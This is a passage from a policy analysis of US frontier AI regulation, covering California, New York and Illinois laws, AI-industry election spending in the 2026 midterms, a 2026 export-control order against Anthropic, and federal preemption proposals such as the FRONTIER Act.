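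In an August 21 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version of the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. Of all the cases here, this is the clearest evidence of a company changing a bill, because Anthropic made its requests in writing and legislators adopted many of them within a month. But legislators had heard similar complaints from others and needed votes, so Anthropic may have only made it easier for them to make changes they would have made anyway.

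Newsom vetoed the bill in September despite Anthropic's support. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it as a threat to innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their opposition is a plausible cause of the veto, but members of Newsom's own party also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that the amendments were an improvement but left "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". They may have been listening to the same companies or have reached this view independently.

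Newsom gave other reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, still defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and takes no account of where customers use it. If these had been his main objections, he should have wanted a law based on how people use AI. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, with no shutdown requirement, no audits and no new regulator. The size of the burden therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. This is consistent with the companies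 having persuaded him, but also with his having worried about California's economy without any prompting.

The advice of the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto is another explanation for the lighter law. The group's June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July. But the group also saw value in outside evaluation, which legislators added to the bill and then dropped. Its advice explains this omission less well than it explains most of what is in the law. Industry lobbying is a likelier cause of the omission, although legislators may also have doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators.

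OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with the federal government or had signed the EU's code of practice. The final law lets companies follow federal rules instead of the state's only for incident reporting, so OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, a few weeks before Newsom signed it.

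The veto of SB 1047 was a success for the companies that opposed it, because it delayed state regulation by about a year and led to a much lighter law, SB 53. New York and Illinois later copied most of SB 53's text, and Bullock notes that some transparency provisions in a 2026 draft federal bill are also "lifted almost verbatim" from it. A company that gets a phrase changed in the first law may therefore influence several later ones without lobbying for each.

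### New York's changes before signature

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the version about to take effect. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained at the time that the bill was too broad and could expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Investors and trade groups opposed it more strongly.

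Governor Hochul's changes moved the act toward what companies had asked for. They removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, replaced most of the text with language from California's law, and exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties.

But not all of the changes favored the companies. Hochul kept a deadline for reporting incidents that is much shorter than California's, and she added an oversight office, funded by the developers, that can write rules. She would probably have left both out if she had simply been giving in to pressure.

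A wish for similar laws in New York and California explains more of the changes. When the New York legislature passed the bill in June, California had no such law to copy. By December California had enacted SB 53, and a company already preparing to comply with it could hardly claim that a New York law with the same wording was unworkable. But companies had also asked for uniformity, so they may still have influenced the changes.

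Federal pressure may also have played a part. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If Hochul expected a lawsuit, she had good reason to stay close to a law that another large state would also be defending.

Most of the election spending against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, came after Hochul had agreed to the changes, so it could not have done much to alter the act's text. It could only punish Bores and warn other legislators. Legislators had already passed the stricter version when Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, but Hochul may have taken the threat into account.

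### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois's SB 315 included the outside audit that California had dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, even though it was stricter than the law OpenAI had tried to soften a year earlier.

The endorsements probably made it harder for opponents to call the bill unworkable, since two of the companies with the most to lose had accepted it. But the endorsements don't show that either company caused the audit requirement. Legislators could have taken the idea from California's July 2025 draft, and a company that thinks a bill will pass anyway can gain goodwill by supporting it.

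OpenAI may have changed its approach for several reasons. It hoped that similar laws in the large states would become a national standard, and because audits do not begin until 2028, Congress has time to replace them. The politics had also changed since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock reports that a Republican had spent months looking for a Democratic partner to draft a federal bill that would override state laws, and that the announcement led Representative Lori Trahan to join him. If one model could change the positions of a member of Congress and White House officials, it may also have changed those of OpenAI and Illinois legislators.

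Governor Pritzker signed the act in July, within weeks of Bores's defeat in a New York primary. That warning may have deterred other politicians, but it did not stop him. He may have felt safe signing because he thought voters wanted the law, or because he did not expect a network active in congressional races to oppose him.

### What the election money achieved in 2026

AI-focused political committees spent about $72.3 million on candidates in the 2026 midterms, by the count Gage uses. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $250 million in many headlines combines AI and cryptocurrency spending, with about $170 million coming from crypto.

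#### The New York primary

The two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million. Earlier reports gave lower figures for spending by his supporters.

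Bores came second. All the candidates were Democrats, so the national swing toward the party cannot explain the result, and the race is a better test of AI money than most. But Bores's side spent more and lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, got another advocate of regulation in his place. The result may still have been worth the money if the group's aim was to frighten legislators elsewhere, though New York voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

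#### Leading the Future's losses

The network did badly in the general election. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered, and it lost all of them: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's House race in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's House race in North Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, records that the network's $509,000 for Buckhout went to her primary campaign. Some commentators count only South Carolina as competitive, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

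The most expensive of these losses was in South Carolina, where the network spent an estimated $3.2 million (federal filings) to $4.8 million (press reports) on Graham. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

Most of Leading the Future's wins were in safe seats, where the winner did not need its help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such wins inflate a success rate by breaking down spending by the crypto group Fairshake, which advertised a rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. A political committee can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win.

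Spending on safe seats can reward allies and gain a hearing from people who will be in Congress for years, but it cannot change who is elected. It also frightens nobody, and White argues that much of the crypto committees' power came from lawmakers' fear of them. The same reasoning applies to AI committees that copied their strategy.

#### Mixed results for Public First

Public First backed candidates of both parties, but its Democrats did much better than its Republicans. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

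Two smaller groups that want stricter rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five, with both opposing Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California.

#### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

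A group that opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat would have looked successful in the 2026 midterms even if it had spent nothing, because Democrats did very well that year. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas that they had last won in 1932. They also gained more than 40 House seats.

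Public First used similar methods to support candidates of both parties, so its record is a rough test of how much its support mattered. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so party predicted the results much better than the network's support did. The House race in Florida's 25th district fits this pattern. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat, won with the backing of Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter rules, against a Republican backed by Public First.

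Crypto groups spent $64 million to help Husted in the Ohio Senate race, almost as much as all the AI committees spent nationwide, and he still lost to Sherrod Brown. He might have lost by more without that money. It would be hard to attribute the result to either AI money or AI policy.

A better estimate would compare each candidate with similar candidates whom the networks ignored. If Republicans in comparable states did 9 points worse than in the previous election and Graham did too, the money spent on her race had no visible effect. If she did only 5 points worse, the money may have gained her 4 points. The comparison would still be imperfect because political committees choose their races, so their money will seem to hurt if they back candidates in trouble and to help if they back safe ones.

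Exit polls do not establish how much AI influenced votes. Gage cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports from NBC's polling that voters were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on this and almost every other issue. Both findings can be true, because a voter can have several major reasons and would often have chosen the same party without one of them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

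#### The votes on data centers

Those ballot measures are the clearest evidence of public hostility to part of the industry, because they carried no party label. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some places voted for temporary bans, and others went further, such as Edgewater, Florida, which put a data center ban in its city charter (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*).

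People usually get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't show that 40 of every 41 American towns would reject a data center. Voting against a data center also doesn't mean that someone supports incident reports or audits.

#### Whether the spending provoked a backlash

There is some evidence that the industry's spending had begun to hurt the candidates it supported. Merchant cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. The AI networks also changed their behavior. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October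 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But most of those advertisements would probably have run anyway, because many voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. To show a backlash against the money itself, researchers would need to find that voters turned against candidates after learning who had funded their campaigns. The network's support made it easier to attack Graham as "Data Center Darline," a nickname that tied her to an unpopular industry, but nobody has shown how many votes the attack changed.

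Whatever decided the election, it may still change the rules. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of Leading the Future and AI companies to soften their opposition, and thinks a fairly strong federal law is now much more likely. In the earlier calculation, this means p has gone up, which gives companies more reason to spend on shaping a law and less reason to spend on stopping one that will probably pass anyway.

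### Whether bad relations caused the order against Anthropic

A company's relations with officials might have mattered most in the export-control order of June 2026. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when the Commerce Department issued the order. Bullock describes much of the online discussion that followed as speculation about the administration's motives and the behavior of Anthropic's executives. Officials may instead have acted because of the models' cyber abilities and the reported way around their safeguards.

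If bad relations alone could cause such an order, it would most likely have come in March, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Commerce took no action against Anthropic's models then. It acted three months later, within days of the company's first general release of a Mythos-class model. The timing suggests that Commerce would not have issued the order if the models had been less capable.

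The treatment of OpenAI, which received only a request two weeks later, suggests that relations might have affected the form the action took.

| | Poor relations with the administration | Good relations |
|---|---|---|
| Model with abilities that worried officials | Anthropic, June 2026: an order with criminal penalties | OpenAI, June 2026: a request to limit release |
| Earlier, less capable models | Anthropic, March 2026: a Pentagon label but no export order | OpenAI, March 2026: no comparable action |

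In the table, the Commerce Department and other officials restricted the release of models only when they were worried about what the models could do. In the top row, the company on bad terms with the government got an order, while the company on good terms got a request. But the two models also differed in ways unrelated to politics. Fable 5 was already on the market, and officials believed users could get around its safeguards. OpenAI had shown the government its model before release, when a request was enough to keep it from the public. A company on good terms might also have received an order if it had a faulty model already on sale.

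Anthropic's claim that rival models had the same weakness matters because, if it is true and officials knew it but acted against only one company, the models' abilities cannot fully explain the decision. An independent test of the same bypass on the leading models of June 2026 would show whether the claim is right. Officials' internal messages would show what they knew when they acted, and the lawsuit brought by Anthropic's customer might force the government to disclose some of them.

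Commerce lifted the order's restrictions within 18 days, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued in court for months. If the administration had been using the order to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, it gave up that leverage without getting what it wanted. It could still have meant the order as a punishment or a warning, which would not need to last. A record of what Anthropic did to get the restrictions lifted would help to explain the order. Repairs to the safeguards would suggest that the government was worried about the models' abilities, while concessions on unrelated matters would suggest a political motive.

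## A federal standard in place of state rules

Many of the companies and investors that lobby against state AI laws ask Congress for a single national standard instead. Such a standard could leave frontier labs with almost no duties specific to AI, or it could add federal duties to those the states already impose.

### Four ways to treat state law

A moratorium stops states from enforcing their AI rules without setting federal ones. A ceiling sets federal rules that states may not exceed, while a floor sets federal rules that states may add to. One-for-one preemption displaces only the state duties that the federal law replaces. For example, if Congress required only incident reports, states would lose their own incident-reporting rules but could still require audits.

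| Option | Fragmentation | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Ends for every subject it covers | Falls to whatever general law requires |
| Ceiling | Ends for every subject it covers | Congress decides, even where a state wants more |
| Floor | Continues wherever states add duties | At least the federal level everywhere |
| One-for-one preemption | Ends for the duties Congress takes over | Congress decides for those duties, states for the rest |

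One-for-one preemption sets a ceiling on state rules only within a narrow scope, so how a bill defines its subject matters more than the label its sponsors choose. A ceiling can also be strict. If Congress copied Illinois's law and barred states from going further, the labs would have about the same duties they will have in 2028 anyway. Copying California's law with the same bar would abolish the Illinois audit.

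### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republicans' tax and spending package. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the main House bills of 2026, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the White House then tried to put the same ban into a defense bill. When that failed too, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI laws.

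The ban was a true moratorium because, according to Bullock, it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", sparing only general laws that happen to apply to AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could not have taken effect under it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money.

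An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that the state laws could conflict with. The government could argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

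The order has not removed any of the three state frontier laws. California's is still in force, and New York and Illinois both completed theirs after Trump signed the order. The order's threat of lawsuits may have influenced New York's law. The foundation concluded in June that preemption would require a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

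### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, offered such a compromise on June 4, 2026. They published their 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte accepted federal duties for frontier labs, and Trahan accepted a three-year override of state laws on AI development.

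The draft would have turned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into something close to a regulator. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, along with authority to charge fees and to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Bullock adds that the draft would also have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

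Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatened someone's life. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these duties came largely from the state laws. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to enforce the federal rules.

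CAISI would also have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations in the draft. A large developer would have had to hire one to check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. An auditor could lose its license if it was no longer independent or its methods became obsolete. Licensing would have discouraged auditors from competing to be lenient, which Bullock expects them to do in Illinois.

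The draft weakened another incentive, however, by protecting licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026) makes an exception only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor could still lose its license, but it would not have to pay damages to victims.

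Bullock considers rule-making power the draft's main advantage over the state laws. Congress would set the broad duties and the Commerce Department would fill in the details, including the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. Commerce could then reject a framework as thin as xAI's, which California has no realistic way to do. But Bullock also found that while CAISI could punish a company for not hiring an auditor, the draft did not clearly require the company to act on the auditor's findings.

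### How much state law the draft would have displaced

The June draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Some commentators thought this covered only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock writes that if the draft had clearly been that narrow, most AI safety advocates would have supported it or stayed neutral, because it would have been close to one-for-one preemption.

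Bullock doubts that a court would read "specifically regulating" so narrowly. No earlier federal law uses the phrase, so he compares it with similar wording. A federal law that displaces state rules "relating to" a subject covers any rule connected with that subject. The federal law on junk email displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can decide by reading the state law's text. Bullock places the new phrase between the two. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it treated California's ban on certain meat sales as a rule for slaughterhouses.

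This reading matters more because the draft defines development to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That law would regulate the product, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might conclude that the law regulates development.

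Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced these rules as well as the three frontier laws:

- Texas's bans on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes
- California's AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced its stricter law on algorithmic bias
- Some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

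He is less sure about the many state laws on children and chatbots, such as Idaho's. The sponsors confirmed part of the list. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would displace AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarks. The document also said the frontier laws would be "federalized", but did not explain how that differed from preemption.

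States have some good arguments against the broadest reading of the draft, based on its text. Its stated purpose is to displace state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law written to protect children from chatbots has a different target. The draft also exempts laws on offering or using an AI product after release. Bullock's prediction is therefore strongest for laws that explicitly mention development, like those in Texas, and weaker for the chatbot laws. But companies and states might have needed years of lawsuits to find out which laws the draft overrode, and the override was to last only three years.

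He worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that groups in Trahan's home state called a three-year pause on state action dangerous. Trahan answered that the plan reshaped the states' power without removing it, because federal law would govern only how companies develop models.

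As a side effect of the three-year limit, the section on licensed auditors would have expired at the same time as the override, unless Congress renewed it. States would then have regained their power to require audits just as federal audits ended.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the draft's broad override of state law to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the override's targets. States could still pass general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases.

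The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes much closer to one-for-one preemption, but it still bars some state rules that it doesn't replace. It bars new state duties to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size, while the federal duty covers only certain incidents with models trained on more than 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not make developers report a serious failure of a smaller model, even though federal law would not require that report. States would have lost fewer powers than under the June draft, but the override has no expiry date.

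The word "new" could cause trouble too. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations". A state might argue that a duty it enacted in 2025 is not new. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but clearer wording in the bill could prevent a lawsuit.

Companies' duties under the bill depend on their size.

| Developer | Test, over the past three years | Main duties |
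|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None beyond the compute threshold | Report with each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a safety framework, yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed auditor |

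A new under secretary of commerce would take over the regulatory work that the June draft gave to CAISI, and would have 180 days to set rules for licensing auditors and minimum standards for safety frameworks. The auditor of a very large developer could inspect unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a demanding judgment for a private firm. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce.

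The secretary could then suspend the model's release, internal use or development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. The secretary could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days before the company could bring an ordinary court challenge, compared with 18 days for the June export-control episode.

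But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to publish its final orders and state what the company must do to get them lifted. Anthropic had neither protection in June. The government might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as the risk of a model reaching a foreign military. That risk was one of the grounds for the June order.

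### The Senate talks and the proposals after the midterms

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. The main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan, citing a September Reuters report, says the bill would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws.

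Unlike anything in the state laws, a duty of care concerns the product rather than the paperwork. A company could publish a complete framework and still break the law by designing its model carelessly. The burden would depend on the wording, and the negotiators had published no text. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

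*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the Senate bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

While the senators were still negotiating, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to add rules. They also argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

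House members moved toward that position after the midterm elections. On November 19, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, a plan from two Democrats and a Republican. Trahan wrote on December 1 that she was updating the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would place evaluators inside the largest labs and require reports of near misses. If a developer failed to control catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific corrections or pause a model. These powers would close the gap Bullock found in June, when nothing clearly obliged a company to act on an audit.

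Both plans would reportedly let stronger state laws stand, which would make the federal law a floor. This is a large change for Trahan, whose June draft and July bill both set ceilings. Its effect will depend on how the final text defines "stronger". A 72-hour deadline is plainly stronger than a 15-day one, but an annual audit is harder to compare with continuous assessment by a licensed firm.

### Whether a single standard would protect innovation

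Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present uniform rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte said the June draft would promote innovation as well as safety. The reasoning is that a company with one set of rules spends less on compliance, can plan further ahead, and so develops more. This works only if the federal law passes, is less burdensome than the state laws combined, and keeps up with the technology, and if states don't add rules of their own.

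#### Would it be lighter?

The federal bills keep most of the states' duties and add to them. A breach of California's law can cost up to $1 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day, so a single breach that lasted a month could cost $30 million. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, while California's law does so only if someone dies or is hurt.

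Replacing three near-identical state laws with one would save a company at the $500 million threshold about $2 million a year, based on the illustrative figures used earlier. Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor would almost certainly cost a very large lab more than that. Smaller covered developers would need only the annual compliance audit, which resembles what Illinois will require from 2028, so their costs might fall slightly.

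The emergency procedure could help innovation more than replacing the patchwork of state laws would. The state laws don't let any official withdraw a model, but the federal government has already done so once, under a statute written for other purposes. A law that made such orders public, temporary and open to challenge would reduce a risk that worries both the labs and the businesses that depend on them. Congress could pass those limits without displacing any state law.

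#### Would it pass?

Preemption has made federal AI bills harder to pass. More than 250 state lawmakers have opposed federal efforts to override their laws, according to Fortune (2026), which calls preemption one of the most difficult parts of a federal package. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called passing such a law "a pretty heavy lift".

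The delay also reduces how much preemption can save, because by the time a federal law could replace the state laws, the labs will already have hired the staff and written the documents those state laws require.

#### Would it keep pace with the technology?

Rule-making helps here because an agency can rewrite a standard without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the minimum standards for safety frameworks and a review of the coverage thresholds at least every two years. It also lets auditors develop their own methods, but they lose their licenses if those methods become obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that this will work better than "freezing" perfect rules in place.

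But the under secretary could only raise the thresholds. Raising them would keep ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper, but if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to act to bring it under the law. Bullock's main objection to broad preemption is that Congress acts much less readily than states. A framework that was adequate in 2026 could stay in place for years after it became outdated.

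A gap in regulation could come sooner, during the transition to federal rules. In a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that preemption is quick to enact, while test methods and qualified auditors take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because its override of state rules has no separate start date. The override would apply once the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. For most of that year, they might have no legal duty to publish one anywhere. The bill also does not make the override depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, perhaps as compelled speech, states might still be unable to enforce their own. Congress could solve both problems by making each state duty lapse only once its federal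 replacement is working.

#### Would states stay out?

The FRONTIER Act would mostly leave alone the laws on chatbots and other uses of AI that make up most of the patchwork of state rules, so a start-up with a companion chatbot would gain little from it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* says states are "always happy to fill the policy vacuum" when Washington does not act, and a narrow federal law would leave them plenty to regulate.

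States might turn to heavier rules. On a plain reading, the FRONTIER Act stops them from requiring disclosures, audits and incident reports, but not from banning the release of dangerous models or requiring a kill switch. New York could bring back the ban on unreasonably risky releases that Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act. A court might decide that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme, even though the bill does not expressly prohibit it. If such rules stood, companies would be free of the state duties that were easiest to meet but would still face the ones most likely to delay a model.

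Enforcement could also vary between states. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, though a federal case over the same violations would put their cases on hold. Their interpretations of a single law should differ less than fifty separate state laws would, but a company would still have to monitor how each attorney general enforced it.

### Whether a floor would leave the patchwork in place

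The case against a floor is that it adds a federal law without removing any state laws. On the same illustrative figures, a company at the threshold would pay $16 million a year under a single federal law, $19 million under a federal law plus three similar state laws, and $34 million if the three state laws differed. A floor also would not stop a large state from requiring a 60-day test before release, which could cost a leading lab far more than paperwork.

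Supporters of a floor answer that a good federal law would give states less reason to add their own rules. Illinois legislators wrote an audit requirement when no federal one existed, and they might not have done so otherwise. Fortune argues that the states are more likely to create a de facto national standard than 50 different regimes, and the nearly identical text of the three frontier laws supports this so far. The prediction is less certain for the next few years, since California is reconsidering its definition of an incident and Hochul has talked about kill switches.

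Congress could also combine a federal floor with a rule against duplication. States could set stricter duties, but a state that required the same thing as the federal law would have to accept the federal filing. California and Illinois already allow some substitution. In the example with three similar state laws, this rule would remove most of the extra $3 million. Real differences between states would remain, but the states would have chosen them deliberately, and their voters could judge them.

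A floor therefore does little to reduce fragmentation, but it is a safe choice for anyone who expects Congress to set weak standards or fail to update them. A ceiling makes more sense for people who trust Congress to set good standards and keep them current. The evidence favors the floor for now, since three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. One-for-one preemption is a reasonable compromise if the override is no wider than the federal duties and takes effect at the same time. Neither of the two House texts from 2026 met both conditions.

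### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a broad ceiling much less likely. They were already uneasy about preemption. Bullock reports that the House Democrats' AI commission said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights federal testing among them. Her committee oversees the Commerce Department, so her view of CAISI's role will carry more weight once Democrats have the majority.

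The Democrats still cannot legislate alone. Trump can veto any federal bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

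Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. It would make testing compulsory, require government approval of the most powerful models, and override state laws more narrowly. He thinks Trump might sign it because the election went so badly for his party and because AI companies are softening their opposition. This is a guess about how Trump will react to the defeat, and Hashim himself says nothing is certain with Trump.

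Preemption may be what the Democrats can offer in return. Trump has demanded one federal standard since 2025, and Republicans such as Obernolte accepted new duties for the labs partly to get it. They would have little reason to vote for a bill that overrode no state laws, while overriding only the state duties that duplicate federal ones would be a small concession for the Democrats. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws will remain in force, and federal officials worried about a model will have only the improvised powers they used in June.

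## Coordination among companies and between governments

Companies and governments can also reduce the cost of regulation by coordinating, whether or not Congress passes a law. Coordination can help with three problems:

- Companies that would all accept a precaution, such as a longer safety test, may each fear losing customers by adopting it alone.
- Regulators may ask for the same evidence in different forms, so a company does the same work several times.
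- Officials may discover that a model is dangerous only after its release, and then resort to something as blunt as the June export-control order.

Joint commitments can ease a company's fear of acting alone, though antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Only governments can stop regulators from duplicating one another's work, and governments need the companies' help to avoid surprises.

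### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

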